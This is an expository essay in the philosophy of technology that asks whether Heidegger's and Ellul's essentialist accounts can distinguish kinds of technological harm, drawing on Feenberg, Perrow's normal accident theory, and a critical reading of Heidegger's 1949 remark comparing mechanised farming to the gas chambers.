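# Can essentialist accounts of technology distinguish different kinds of technological harm?

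## What does it mean to say that technology has an essence?

In the philosophy of technology, essentialism is the view that modern technology as a whole has a single character, which explains what matters most about it. Essentialists can admit that a dam differs from a radio, but they think what the two share matters more than how they differ. Critics doubt that this view can make sense of the differences between the harms people trace to technology, such as a machine press crushing a hand, a reservoir flooding a village, or a bomb destroying a city. Defenders reply that the critics have misunderstood what kind of thing an essence is.

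The best-known essentialist account comes from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger's 1954 essay *The Question Concerning Technology*. Heidegger had joined the Nazi party and, as Sanderson notes in *Martin Heidegger on Technology*, never publicly renounced his membership or apologised for it. He denied that he was doing philosophy of technology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* entry, he regarded technology's grip on modern society as a symptom of a mistaken attitude to Being (roughly, to what it is for anything to be) that had been growing for almost twenty-five centuries.

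Much of the later debate over Heidegger's essentialism has been among three philosophers. Andrew Feenberg, its leading critic, studied in the late 1960s under Heidegger's former pupil Herbert Marcuse. Hubert Dreyfus, an American interpreter of Heidegger, defended the approach. Iain Thomson (2000) also defended it in *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology*, a response to Feenberg's book *Questioning Technology*.

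### From a means to a way of revealing

Heidegger starts with what he thinks everyone already believes, that technology is a means to an end and something human beings do. He calls this the instrumental and anthropological definition, and he accepts that it is correct, since a jet aircraft and a sawmill in a Black Forest valley are both means to ends. But he argues that a correct definition can still miss what a thing is. He also thinks this one misleads people in practice. Those who regard technology as a means will see the whole problem as how to handle it properly, and the more it seems to slip from their control, the more urgently they will want to master it.

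Heidegger asks what a means is. A means brings something about, so it is a kind of cause, and he turns to Aristotle's four causes, using a silver chalice as his example. The chalice has a material (the silver), a form (the shape of a chalice rather than a brooch), an end (the sacrificial rite) and a maker (the silversmith). Modern readers take "cause" to mean only a maker producing an effect. Heidegger claims that the Greeks understood all four as jointly responsible for the chalice, and that the silversmith's part was to consider the other three and gather them. Together the four let the chalice appear as a chalice. He calls this bringing-forth, or *poiesis* in Greek, and counts natural growth as a case of it, as when a blossom opens. Whatever is brought forth comes out of concealment, so bringing-forth is a revealing. He concludes that technology is a way of revealing and not merely a means.

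Plunkett (2021), in *Technology, Dwelling, and Nature as "Resource"*, explains "revealing" through Heidegger's earlier notion of a world, a background of shared practices, ideas and social structures that makes everyday activities intelligible to the people engaged in them. Things always appear as something against such a background. A forest, for example, can appear as a sacred place or as a quantity of timber. A way of revealing is how things in general appear to people at a given time, before anyone has formed an opinion about them.

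Heidegger's argument so far relies heavily on Greek words, and he himself raises the natural objection that it may suit the silversmith but fail for modern machines, which depend on exact physics. He answers that modern technology also reveals, but in a different way, though he does not really derive this claim. Plunkett, who is trying to reconstruct a coherent position from the later writings, describes them as often metaphorical and unsystematic. Here the argument depends almost entirely on whether Heidegger's examples show the difference.

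### The windmill and the Rhine

Heidegger calls the modern manner of revealing challenging-forth (*Herausfordern*), in which people demand that nature supply energy they can extract and store. He says the old windmill does not do this, because it depends entirely on the wind's blowing and does not unlock energy from the air in order to store it. By contrast, people mine and stockpile coal so that it is on call to give off heat, which makes the steam that drives a factory. He thinks farming has changed in the same way. The peasant put seed in the soil and watched over its growth, whereas agriculture is now the mechanised food industry. In a 1949 lecture, he had extended this remark into a comparison with the gas chambers.

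Heidegger's main example is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. The river's pressure turns turbines, which drive the machines that generate electricity, and a power station sends the electricity out through a network of cables. Heidegger says that the old wooden bridge was built into the river, whereas the river is now built into the power plant. In his account, the river is now a supplier of water power because of what the power station is. He asks readers to compare this river with the Rhine of Friedrich Hölderlin's hymn. To the objection that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape, he replies that perhaps it is, but as something for tour groups to inspect when the vacation industry sends them there.

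Both the miller and the engineer put a natural force to work for human ends, and Sanderson points out that Heidegger does not distinguish them by the sophistication of their devices. Storage alone cannot distinguish them either, although Heidegger mentions it when he exempts the windmill from his critique of modern technology. A medieval mill pond held water for the wheel, and a hydroelectric plant that runs on a river's ordinary flow stores hardly any.

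On the more promising reading, the power system differs from the windmill because it is a chain in which each element counts only for what it passes on to the next. The miller waits for wind and grinds when it comes. In the power system everything tends, in Heidegger's phrase, toward "the maximum yield at the minimum expense". He lists the operations as unlocking energy, transforming it, storing it, distributing it and switching it about, and adds that the series never simply comes to an end. On this reading, the power system does something worse to the river than use it, because only the river's contribution to the chain still counts.

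Even so, the contrast is historically shaky. In *Heidegger and Marcuse*, Feenberg observes that ancient mining looks a lot like modern technology on a smaller scale, and that somebody had to mine the silver for the chalice. He thinks that craft and modern technology both combine receiving what materials offer with imposing a plan on them, in different proportions, and that the chalice and the dam are at most symbols of a philosophical point. He seems right about the examples, which illustrate two ways things can appear to people but don't divide actual devices into harmless and harmful ones.

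Heidegger says that under challenging-forth, things become standing-reserve (*Bestand*), meaning stock on call for use. His example is an airliner on a runway. Anyone can regard the airliner as an object, but its role in the transport system is to be available, with every part ready for take-off. An object is partly independent of the person who faces it, whereas the place of standing-reserve depends wholly on what someone will order it to do next. People drift into the same position. Heidegger cites the talk of human resources and of a clinic's supply of patients. He also describes a forester who walks the same path as his grandfather but now works, whether he knows it or not, for an industry that needs cellulose to make paper for newspapers and magazines. Heidegger does not go so far as to say that human beings become mere stock, because they also do the ordering.

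Enframing (*Gestell*) is Heidegger's name for what gathers people into treating everything this way. In ordinary German, a *Gestell* is a rack, a frame or a skeleton. Heidegger hears in it the verb *stellen*, to set or place, and a prefix that gathers many things into one, as in *Gebirg* (a mountain range). Engineers decide to build particular dams, but they do so in a world where rivers already show up as potential power, and he holds that nobody chose or controls this. Enframing takes place through what people do, not as a force acting on them from outside, and he denies that it is an unalterable fate.

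### Why the essence is "nothing technological"

Heidegger's most quoted claim is that the essence of technology is nothing technological. Part of this is a commonplace. What makes every tree a tree is not itself a tree, and, as Thomson puts it, height is not high. But Heidegger uses the comparison with trees only to start the argument, and he withdraws it near the end of the essay. Treeness is a genus that includes oaks, beeches, birches and firs. If enframing were a genus, the steam turbine, the radio transmitter and the cyclotron would each be an enframing, which he thinks is plainly wrong. Machines belong within enframing as stock, and the engineer in the drafting room belongs within it too, but none of them is an instance of it.

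Heidegger draws his alternative account of essence from the German word *Wesen*. He traces it to an old verb, *wesen*, which he equates with *währen*, to last or endure. When people speak of the essence of a house or a state, he suggests, they mean the way it holds sway, runs itself, develops and decays. Plato also took the essence of something to be what endures, but he understood enduring as lasting forever. For him, the essence of a house was therefore the Idea of the house, which stays the same while actual houses are built and fall down. Heidegger sees no reason why only the permanent should count as enduring. He understands an essence as the way something holds sway during a period of history.

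Feenberg, in *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, reports a comparison from Heidegger's defenders that the modern world has a technological form in something like the way the medieval world had a religious one. Medieval ploughs did not share a property of holiness, but the ploughman lived in a world ordered by faith, down to the calendar of his working year. The comparison also helps explain why Heidegger holds that the essence of technology came first, even though modern physics dates from the seventeenth century and machine technology from the later eighteenth. Physicists were already approaching nature as a calculable system of forces, so enframing was at work before there were power machines.

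A claim that all technologies share some property can be refuted by finding one that lacks it. Heidegger's account is harder to refute because it is about how a whole period understands things, and one harmless bicycle is not a counterexample to that. For the same reason, the account is harder to use, since nobody can infer from enframing what a particular device will do.

Heideggerians distinguish between the ontic and the ontological. An ontic fact is about particular beings, such as the height of a dam, its output, or the number of families who had to move. An ontological matter concerns how beings are understood, such as seeing a river as a source of power. Two engineers could agree on every ontic fact about the Rhine plant even if only one of them saw the river as more than a source of power. Feenberg draws a similar line between an instrumental account of technology, which concerns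 what devices do for human desires, and an ontological account, which concerns how a technological spirit structures a whole world. He remarks that the ontological account is not really about technology in the usual sense of devices and their uses.

Heidegger writes that the threat to humanity comes from enframing, and not in the first instance from potentially lethal machines. Enframing could drive out every other way of revealing, and hide the fact that it is only one way, until people understood everything, themselves included, as resources. This ontological danger differs from particular harms, meaning the injuries, deaths, losses and injustices that people can trace to specific technologies. Sanderson finds no indication that Heidegger would have worried about fossil fuels or nuclear weapons. That goes a little beyond the essay, where Heidegger ranks lethal machines as a lesser danger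 but does not deny that they kill. Still, he shows very little interest in the differences among the lesser dangers. He mentions that people can release atomic energy for destruction or for peaceful use, but does not pursue the difference. His hope is also ontological, since he thinks people who recognise enframing as one way of revealing may recover others, perhaps through art.

### Neutrality and control

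Essentialists have several rivals. In *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, an undergraduate lecture, Feenberg (2003) sorts theories of technology by two questions. The first is whether technology is neutral or carries values of its own. The second is whether people can decide how it develops or whether it develops by its own laws, which inventors and engineers merely follow.

| | People can control technology | Technology is autonomous |
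|---|---|---|
| Technology is neutral | Instrumentalism | Determinism |
| Technology carries values | Critical theory | Substantivism |

Instrumentalism is the view that technology is neutral and under human control, and most people in modern societies hold it without having thought about it. Feenberg illustrates it with the American slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people", since a gun can be used equally well to rob a bank or to enforce the law. Determinists agree that technology is neutral but deny that people control it. They think that technology serves basic human needs, as the car extends the feet and the computer extends the brain, and that societies have to adapt to its advance. Feenberg counts Marx and the post-war modernisation theorists as determinists, and notes that determinists are usually optimists.

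In his account, Japan's Meiji-era government was at first firmly instrumentalist. It imported Western technology to strengthen the country while keeping traditional values, but the technology soon appeared to undermine those values, as a determinist would expect. He considers the case unresolved because people disagree about how distinctive Japanese society has remained.

Substantivists deny both that technology is neutral and that people control it. Feenberg explains their view by contrasting money with religion. Money, at first sight, can serve almost any way of life, whereas a religion commits the believer to one. Substantivists think technology is like religion. A society that takes it up has chosen a life devoted to efficiency and power, and its older values will not survive. Feenberg's most famous example is Heidegger, for whom people may control the world through technology but do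 not control their own obsession with control. Feenberg's own position is critical theory. He agrees that technology carries values, but thinks that different designs carry different ones and that the public can have a say in which. For example, a society that supplies its people with guns differs from one that disarms them, and the public can choose between the two through legislation.

Swer (2014), in *Determining technology*, warns that a reader who knows a philosopher's camp in advance tends to find in the work only what the label led them to expect. These labels are also used inconsistently. Swer records a common usage in which Heidegger counts as a determinist, although determinists in Feenberg's table think technology is neutral and Heidegger does not.

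The French sociologist Jacques Ellul published a second essentialist account, *The Technological Society* (Ellul, 1954), in the same year as Heidegger's essay. Its subject is what he calls technique. *Ellul and Technique* explains that the term covers the whole body of rational methods for achieving absolute efficiency in every field of human activity, with machines only a by-product. An office procedure therefore belongs to technique as much as a lathe does. Ellul asserts that technique "has become autonomous" (quoted by Feenberg) in all modern societies, regardless of their political ideology. The Greeks, on Ellul's reading, made a conscious effort to keep it within bounds. He and Heidegger describe a similar predicament, but Heidegger writes about how things show up for people, and Ellul about how societies organise what they do. Historians and sociologists can check Ellul's claims against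 evidence more directly.

Essentialism has no box of its own in the table, and it is not quite the same as substantivism. Feenberg nearly equates the two, since the substantivists he has in mind find the same values, efficiency and power, in every technical system. But his two questions do not require this. Someone could hold that technologies carry values nobody controls, and also that the car's values have little to do with the contraceptive pill's. Heidegger and Ellul further claim that one thing (enframing for Heidegger, technique for Ellul) is at work throughout technology. This claim of unity makes it difficult to tell harms apart, and someone who only denied that technology is neutral would not face that difficulty.

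## What must an account do to tell harms apart?

Feenberg charges that essentialists cannot tell electricity from atom bombs. Whether he is right depends on what telling harms apart involves. This reference uses its own test, which neither side of the dispute proposed. The test separates three things an account can do with harms: classify them (how two harms differ), rank them (which is worse, and by what measure), and guide the remedy (who should do what).

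An account succeeds if its own concepts distinguish between harms. Heidegger knew that a bomb kills more people than a radio, but anyone can know this without the concept of enframing, so his knowing it doesn't show that his account can distinguish harms. However, a philosopher who set out only to describe what harms have in common is not wrong to leave them unranked.

### Where harms differ

A crushed hand, a flooded village and a bombed city differ in at least six ways.

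| | A press crushes a hand | A reservoir floods a village | A bomb destroys a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | The operator | The villagers | The city's people, and perhaps later generations |
| What they lose | A hand, perhaps a livelihood | Homes, land, a community | Their lives and the city |
| Mechanism | The press closes while the operator is reaching in | Water rises behind the dam | Blast, fire and, with an atom bomb, radiation |
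| Accident or design | Accident | Design, as an accepted side effect | Design, as the purpose |
| Reversibility | Compensation, but no new hand | The families can resettle, but the village is gone | Survivors can rebuild, but the dead stay dead |
| Who could prevent it | The factory owner or the maker of the press | The authority that approved the dam | Governments and armed forces |

People can agree about features like these and still disagree about which harm is worse. The sociologist Charles Perrow discusses polling research on this in *Normal Accidents* (1984, enlarged 1999). As Dick Piccard's *Book Review* (2011) summarises it, experts and members of the public compared thirty activities on characteristics such as how voluntary, familiar and catastrophic their risks were. The two groups agreed about those characteristics but not about how risky the activities were overall. The experts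 seemed to rely on death figures, while the public gave more weight to uncertainty, catastrophe and future generations.

Anyone who ranks harms has to say what measure they are using. Piccard compares fifty people who die on a state's roads over a holiday weekend with fifty who die in a town of a hundred after a nuclear accident. Both events kill the same number of people, but only the accident destroys a community.

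Philosophers also disagree about what makes something a harm at all. On the counterfactual comparative account, as Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event is overall harmful for someone if and only if that person would have been better off in the closest possible world where it did not occur, meaning a world as much like the actual one as its absence allows. The main difficulty is preemption. If a gunman kills a man whom a second gunman would otherwise have killed a moment later, the victim would have been hardly any better off without the first shot, so the account implies that the first gunman did him little or no harm. Immerman writes in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* that this has led some philosophers to suggest giving up the account, and perhaps even the notion of harm. Still, counterfactual accounts remain dominant, as Adam Wingårdh acknowledges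 in the abstract for LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026).

The comparative account is good enough for the cases in the table. The villagers are worse off than if nobody had built the dam, and the same kind of comparison works for the press and the bomb. The account brings all three under one concept while preserving the differences shown in the table. It is harder to apply to enframing, because nobody can say with much confidence how people would have fared in the nearest world where rivers never came to appear as stock, or even which world that would be.

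### Three strengths of unifying claim

A general concept need not erase the differences among the things it covers. Zoologists class both whales and mice as mammals and still recognize that only whales live in the sea. The concept also helps explain why both animals suckle their young, since they inherited this trait from a common ancestor. Someone would treat the two animals alike only if they thought being a mammal was all that mattered.

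Claims that unify harms also vary in strength:

- The sharing claim is that the harms have some feature in common.
- The explanatory claim is that this shared feature explains the harms.
- The exclusive claim is that nothing but the shared feature matters for the response.

Only the exclusive claim makes the differences between harms irrelevant. Someone who makes the explanatory claim can still think that one harm is far worse than another, and that different people should deal with them. This holds even if the shared feature is not a genus, and Heidegger denies that enframing is one. For example, a single drought may ruin a farmer's wheat and shut down a town's hydroelectric plant, but the farmer and the town will need different help.

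Feenberg makes a unifying claim of his own in *Normal Accidents and Macro-Systems*. He argues that complexity is the problem in both the Chernobyl reactor accident and global warming, but he also distinguishes them in three ways. The reactor's operators did not foresee the accident, whereas a scientist warned of global warming more than a century ago. The parts of a reactor affect one another almost at once, while cars, oil supply, suburbs and factories are more loosely connected. And an engineer can change a component, but environmentalists have to persuade millions or billions of people to change how they live.

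### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow developed a fuller unifying account after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In Piccard's summary, two cooling pumps stopped. Emergency pumps came on, but valves left shut since maintenance two days earlier blocked their flow. A relief valve then stuck open, while an indicator light showed only that the control system had signalled it to close. All this took thirteen seconds. Following their training, the operators cut back the emergency water, which made things worse, and over half the core melted. Perrow says in his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* that operators would have easily handled any of the four failures on its own.

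He explains such accidents by two characteristics of a system. The first, interactive complexity, is the potential for failures to combine in ways that designers did not anticipate and operators cannot understand in time. It increases when unrelated parts sit close together, when one component serves several subsystems, and when operators have to infer what is happening from indirect readings. A chemical plant, for example, may use waste heat from one process to warm another, so trouble in one spreads to the other. The opposite is linear interaction, as on an assembly line, where a failure in the middle does not combine unexpectedly with one near the end.

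Tight coupling means a system has little slack. Its processes cannot be delayed, the steps come in a fixed order, and there is only one way to get the result. Where a system is both complex and tightly coupled, a few small failures can spread before anyone works out what they are. Perrow calls the resulting accidents "normal" because they come from the system's own characteristics, not because they are frequent.

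The two characteristics vary separately, and he places dozens of activities by them. These are some of his placements:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, power grids, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, the post office | Mines, universities, research firms |

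A dam is linear because engineers can understand how it fails, but tightly coupled because they cannot isolate the failure once it starts. A university has many unexpected interactions, but it keeps working because another teacher can fill in for an absent one.

The two axes also affect which remedies are suitable. Perrow thinks accidents in dams, mines and factories commonly result from preventable component failures. Warning also matters. The Vaiont dam disaster in Italy came without warning and killed 3,000 people, whereas a few hours' notice saved most of those below the Teton dam in the United States. In complex, tightly coupled systems, extra safety devices may do more harm than good, because they add parts that can interact with the rest. He would rather make such systems simpler and more loosely coupled, reduce their size, or move them away from cities. They are also hard to manage,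 because tight coupling requires central control and fast obedience, while complexity requires operators who are free to use their own judgement. A nuclear plant needs both, and he found no way for an organisation to provide both.

For Perrow, who should act on a risk depends on how much control the people exposed to it have. Drivers and skiers have some control over their risks, and the market gives them a crude way to choose safer products. People who live below a dam or travel in an airliner have almost no control, so he wants government to intervene. He also objects to analysts who treat a risk that a firm imposes for profit, and could reduce, like a risk that skiers accept for pleasure.

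Perrow's ranking depends on catastrophic potential. He distinguishes operators, users such as passengers, bystanders, and future generations, and leaves operators out when he compares worst cases. A review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* (1985) calls the ranking essentially a body count. That is a little unfair, given how much weight he puts on bystanders and future generations, but the ranking is rough. He put nuclear power, nuclear weapons and DNA research at the top. He placed chemical plants lower because he expected their accidents to kill hundreds of bystanders rather than thousands. Months after the book appeared, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands.

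He then compares catastrophic potential with the cost of alternatives, and sorts technologies into three groups:

| Policy | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Abandon | Nuclear power, nuclear weapons |
| Restrict | DNA research, some marine transport |
| Tolerate and improve | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, road traffic |

Nuclear plants and chemical plants are both complex and tightly coupled, yet Perrow would abandon nuclear power and keep the chemical industry. So he makes the explanatory claim but not the exclusive one. His later paper, *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (Perrow, 2011), still held that some complex systems are too dangerous to exist.

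Perrow also limits what his explanation covers. Feenberg cites Chernobyl as a normal accident, but Perrow denies that it was one, and says the same of Bhopal, the *Challenger* space shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. He thinks that designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes in each case. The distinction affects the remedy, because calling an avoidable accident normal excuses the people who should have prevented it. It also leaves several of the most notorious accidents of the 1980s outside his theory, and Hopkins complains in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents. Ordinary pollution falls outside it too, because factories and power stations pollute by design. Perrow's account therefore passes the test for accidents, but it is much less useful for harms that people cause knowingly in the normal course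 of business.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that where Perrow places industries in his scheme does not match their safety records. Commercial aircraft rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, though he puts both among the complex, tightly coupled systems. Mining, which he considers fairly loosely coupled, has always been dangerous. They blame his vague definitions and his habit of giving a whole industry one position when the designs within it vary. They also quote a footnote in which he admits that he may have inferred some positions from a rough idea of how often the systems had accidents. If he did, he could not use those positions to explain the accidents.

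His reply about mining is fair. The chart concerns accidents that come from interacting failures, and most mining deaths have other causes, as when a reversing bulldozer crushed a worker in a Wyoming uranium mine. His reply about aircraft and weapons is that system accidents are rare even where they are inevitable. That is consistent, but it makes his position hard to refute. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that, on his assumptions, no record of safe operation rules out a future normal accident.

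Perrow said in the same footnote that, to address the circularity, researchers would have to test the scheme on new systems with more rigorous concepts. He later cited a study by Wolf and Berniker, who worked out how to measure complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry, and he took their results to support him. Measuring actual plants is close to what Leveson and colleagues think he should have done from the start, but it makes his case for abandoning all nuclear power harder to defend. He himself reports that Canadian reactors are said to be safer and more forgiving than American ones, though much less efficient. He doubted that better designs could go far enough, partly because any large reactor core keeps giving off heat for days after it shuts down. Even so, a regulator who accepted both of his axes could reasonably close some reactors and leave others running.

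## Why did Heidegger call mechanised farming and the gas chambers the same in essence?

Monoskop's *Martin Heidegger* records that Heidegger gave four lectures at a club in Bremen on 1 December 1949. They were his first public lectures since the war, and the authorities still barred him from teaching. In the second, "Das Ge-Stell", he said that agriculture had become a mechanised food industry, "in essence the same" as producing corpses in gas chambers and extermination camps, blockading and starving countries, and making hydrogen bombs (*Bremen and Freiburg Lectures*, trans. Andrew Mitchell, 2012).

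No other remark of Heidegger's makes essentialism look so blind to the differences between harms, and Feenberg would later use the Holocaust as an example against him. The four things differ in ways that anyone can list:

| | What the organisers want | Who suffers | Who could stop or change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised farming | Cheap and plentiful food | Displaced farm workers, livestock | Farmers, buyers, governments |
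| Extermination camps | The death of a whole people | Jews above all, also Roma and others | The state that runs them, or armies that defeat it |
| Blockade and starvation | Surrender or concessions | Everyone inside, the weakest first | The blockading government |
| Hydrogen bombs | Deterrence, or the destruction of an enemy | In 1949 nobody, since no country had built one | Governments and armed forces |

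Heidegger knew most of this. What matters for the test is whether his own concepts distinguish any of the four from the others.

### The argument of the lecture

Before making the comparison, Heidegger discusses a coffin. A village carpenter makes it for a dead peasant, and it stands in the farmhouse where the dead man still lingers, among the family and neighbours whose lives his death affects. In the big city, a motorised burial industry deals with the dead. Heidegger then turns to people ordered into a work service and land treated as a deposit of coal and ore.

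Heidegger says that farming has now joined a series of demands in which people require nitrogen from the air, ore from the soil, uranium from the ore, atomic energy from the uranium, and destruction that can be ordered at will from that energy. The sentence about the gas chambers comes next, and immediately after it he turns to the uses of coal.

Heidegger groups the four because he thinks that in each, people treat what they deal with, whether soil, a population or a metal, as stock to order and process. "In essence" has the sense described earlier, of how something holds sway during a period of history. He is claiming that one way of revealing prevails in both farms and camps. He doesn't mean that they are the same kind of institution, just as he doesn't think a turbine is an enframing.

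This idea is much less absurd than the sentence sounds on its own, but Heidegger gives very little argument for it. He describes the coffin, the ox that drags timber and the coal in some detail, but gives the camps, the blockades and the bombs one clause each. Nothing in the lecture would have persuaded a listener who doubted that a food company and an extermination camp had anything important in common.

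### How the sentence came to light

Heidegger repeated the lectures unaltered in March 1950, then reworked "Das Ge-Stell" into the 1954 essay *The Question Concerning Technology*. There he still says that agriculture is now a mechanised food industry, but he removed the camps, the blockades and the bombs from the sentence. The philosopher Thomas Sheehan pointed out in The New York Review of Books in 1988 that only the first five words of the German survived.

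Sheehan took the full sentence from a 1983 book by Wolfgang Schirmacher, who had quoted a typescript of the lecture. Hardly anyone in France seems to have known of it until the philosopher Philippe Lacoue-Labarthe brought it to public attention, as Julian reports. The complete lecture did not appear in German until 1994, eighteen years after Heidegger's death.

It is unclear whether Heidegger tried to hide the remark. In an exchange of letters with Peter Gordon, Bruce Heinly argues that he did not, since he made it in a public speech that his collected works now print intact. Gordon seems right to reply, more cautiously, that Heidegger may have suppressed it when he revised the lecture, and that nobody has yet established why the revised version omits it.

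The cut has limited philosophical importance, because the essay keeps the argument that led Heidegger to the comparison, including the examples of coal, nitrogen and uranium, and he added almost nothing that would stop a reader from making the comparison again. The one small exception is that the 1954 version mentions the peaceful use of atomic energy, whereas the 1949 series goes straight from atomic energy to destruction.

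### "Do they die?"

Heidegger returned to the camps the same day, in the third lecture, "Die Gefahr" ("The Danger"). He says that hundreds of thousands die *en masse*, then asks three times whether they die. He answers that they perish, are done away with, become pieces of inventory in the production of corpses, and are inconspicuously liquidated in the camps. He adds that, even without such things, millions of impoverished people are now perishing of hunger in China.

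The question sounds grotesque unless one knows the special sense Heidegger gives to dying. In *The Thing*, the first of the Bremen lectures, he had said that only human beings die, because only they are "capable of death as death", whereas an animal merely comes to an end. Dying in this sense means being able to face one's death as one's own. On the kindest reading of "Die Gefahr", Heidegger is saying that the camps wronged their victims not only by killing them but also by taking away the possibility of a death that belonged to them.

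Writers with no wish to excuse Heidegger have said something similar. Babich, in *Heidegger's Questioning After Technology*, quotes Theodor Adorno's remark that in the camps it was no longer an individual who died but a specimen. She also quotes Günther Anders, a former student of Heidegger's, who wrote that the transformation of human beings into raw material began in Auschwitz, where the camp's staff took hair and gold teeth from the corpses. Both men had fled the Nazis. So saying that the camps turned people into material does not in itself play down the crime.

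In the 1954 essay, people such as the forester are never mere stock, because they also do the ordering, whereas the victims in "Die Gefahr" order nothing and have become stock entirely. The German word for what they become, *Bestandstücke*, contains *Bestand*, Heidegger's term for standing-reserve. He could have used this difference as the start of a distinction between the camps and the farms.

Heidegger then moves on to the hungry in China, whom he also describes as perishing and not dying. A famine can come from war, drought, bad government or deliberate policy, and he does not ask which of these caused this one. He also does not say who the people in the camps were or who put them there. There is also something wrong with refusing, on philosophical grounds, to say that they died. Many of the victims knew what was about to happen to them, and some fought back, so Heidegger was in no position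 to say that they had been unable to face death.

### The same and the identical

The most philosophical defence of the farming sentence depends on Heidegger's distinction between the same (*das Selbe*) and the identical or equal (*das Gleiche*). The German sentence uses *das Selbe* all three times. The two words are close in ordinary speech, but Heidegger uses *das Gleiche* for things that are interchangeable, like two coins from one mint, and *das Selbe* for things that belong together but still differ.

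Heidegger distinguishes the same from the equivalent in "Die Gefahr" itself. He says that "World and positionality are the same" ("positionality" is Mitchell's translation of *Gestell*), but adds that the same is "never the equivalent". He describes sameness as a relation of differentiation. He repeated the point in a 1951 lecture on Hölderlin, saying that people can call things the same only when they think of the difference between them.

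A defender can therefore say that Heidegger never equated mechanised farming with the gas chambers, because he called them the same in essence and held that things that are the same must also differ. His texts support this defence, and it answers the crudest version of the complaint, that he saw no difference between them.

The defence shows that the claim of sameness allows for differences, but Heidegger doesn't state any between mechanised farming and the gas chambers. When he calls world and positionality the same, he goes on to say how they are opposed. He says that positionality leaves things unprotected while world lets them be things, and that the two are set against each other "to the very extremes of their essence". After the farming sentence, he describes no opposition between feeding people and killing them, and within a line or two he is talking about coal. The defence therefore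 gives a reason to criticise the sentence, because by Heidegger's own standard its claim of sameness is unfinished until he says how the things differ.

A bolder defence is that the missing difference is the point of the remark. Babich quotes the political theorist Tracy Strong, who says that Heidegger thought of the atom bomb, factory slaughter and the camps as "of a family". Strong denies that this was insensitive and says it reflects Heidegger's understanding that "for a technician the difference between production and destruction is irrelevant". On this reading, Heidegger is describing the technological age's blindness to that difference without sharing it. "Die Gefahr" offers some support, since he says there that under positionality "everything counts as equal".

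There is some truth in Strong's reading. Zyklon B, the poison that the SS used in the gas chambers at Auschwitz, was a commercial pesticide, and a chemist could have worked on it without caring what it killed. But as an interpretation of Heidegger's sentence, the reading has two weaknesses. First, Heidegger says that farming *is* in essence the same as the production of corpses, not that it counts as the same for people who think like technicians. Second, someone who accuses others of ignoring the difference between production and destruction should be able to say why the difference matters. Heidegger did not say why, which is stranger if Strong is right, because Strong's reading gives him a good reason to do so.

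### The letters to Marcuse

By the time of the Bremen lectures, Heidegger's former student Herbert Marcuse had already asked him to say something about the murder of the Jews. Marcuse had worked with Heidegger in Freiburg until December 1932 and left Germany just before Hitler came to power. In 1947 he visited Heidegger at his hut in the Black Forest. Marcuse recalls in *Heidegger's Politics* (Marcuse and Olafson) that the talk was "not exactly very friendly".

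Marcuse wrote to Heidegger on 28 August 1947. Heidegger had told him that he had dissociated himself completely from the Nazi regime from 1934 onwards, that he had criticised it in his lectures and that the Gestapo had watched him. Marcuse said he would take Heidegger's word for it. But in 1933 and 1934 Heidegger had identified so strongly with the regime that many people still saw him as one of its firmest intellectual supporters, and he had never publicly retracted that support. According to Thomson, Marcuse warned that people would interpret continued silence as complicity. Heidegger still refused to make a public statement. He found the sudden conversions of other Nazi intellectuals after the war loathsome.

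On 20 January 1948, Heidegger replied to Marcuse's charge about the millions of murdered Jews. He wrote that if "Jews" were replaced with "East Germans", exactly the same would hold of one of the Allies, by which he meant the Soviet Union and its treatment of Germans in eastern Europe. He allowed that the cases differed in one way, since the whole world knew what had happened since 1945, whereas the Nazis had kept their terror secret from the German people.

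Marcuse replied in May. He asked how Heidegger could equate the torture and annihilation of millions of people with the forced relocation of a population, and said that the whole difference between humanity and inhumanity lay between the two. He thought that anyone who excused a crime by saying that others had done the same made reasoned discussion impossible. Marcuse understated what the expelled Germans suffered, as a great many of them died. But his main point stands, because nobody set out to kill every German east of the Oder the way the Nazis set out to kill every Jew they could reach.

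The one difference Heidegger mentioned works as an excuse, since people can't oppose what they don't know about. Sheehan doubts that he knew so little. The Jewish population of Baden, where Heidegger lived, fell from 20,600 in 1933 to 6,400 in 1940, and that October the authorities deported nearly all who remained. In 1943 and 1944 a regional party newspaper printed threats to exterminate the Jews. None of this proves that Heidegger knew about the gas chambers, but it is hard to believe that he noticed nothing.

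The letter also weakens the defence based on *das Selbe*. It doesn't discuss technology or essences, and Heidegger's German for "exactly the same holds" is the everyday phrase *genau so gilt*. So he was willing to equate the murder of the Jews with other wrongs even when enframing wasn't the subject. This makes it harder to read the farming sentence, from less than two years later, as a remark only about being. It doesn't settle the matter, because a man defending himself in a private letter may write something worse than he believes.

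### What Heidegger left out

Lacoue-Labarthe's criticism is the most interesting because he partly agreed with Heidegger. In *Heidegger, Art and Politics* (first published in French in 1987), he held that Heidegger was right to connect the extermination with technology. But he found the remark scandalously insufficient because it did not mention that the people the Nazis set out to exterminate were Jews. Lacoue-Labarthe thought this fact separated the camps from blockades and nuclear weapons, as well as from farming, and he could not forgive Heidegger for omitting it.

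His objection goes further than a missing name. If the essence of the camps lay in treating people as resources, we would expect the Nazis to have used the Jews as efficiently as they could. To some extent they did, through slave labour and in the ways that Anders describes. But they also killed people who could have worked, when wartime Germany was desperately short of workers. The regime treated most of its Jewish victims as something to get rid of, which the term "standing-reserve" describes poorly. Many were not killed in gas chambers, because German units and their helpers shot well over a million Jews, often at pits near the victims' homes.

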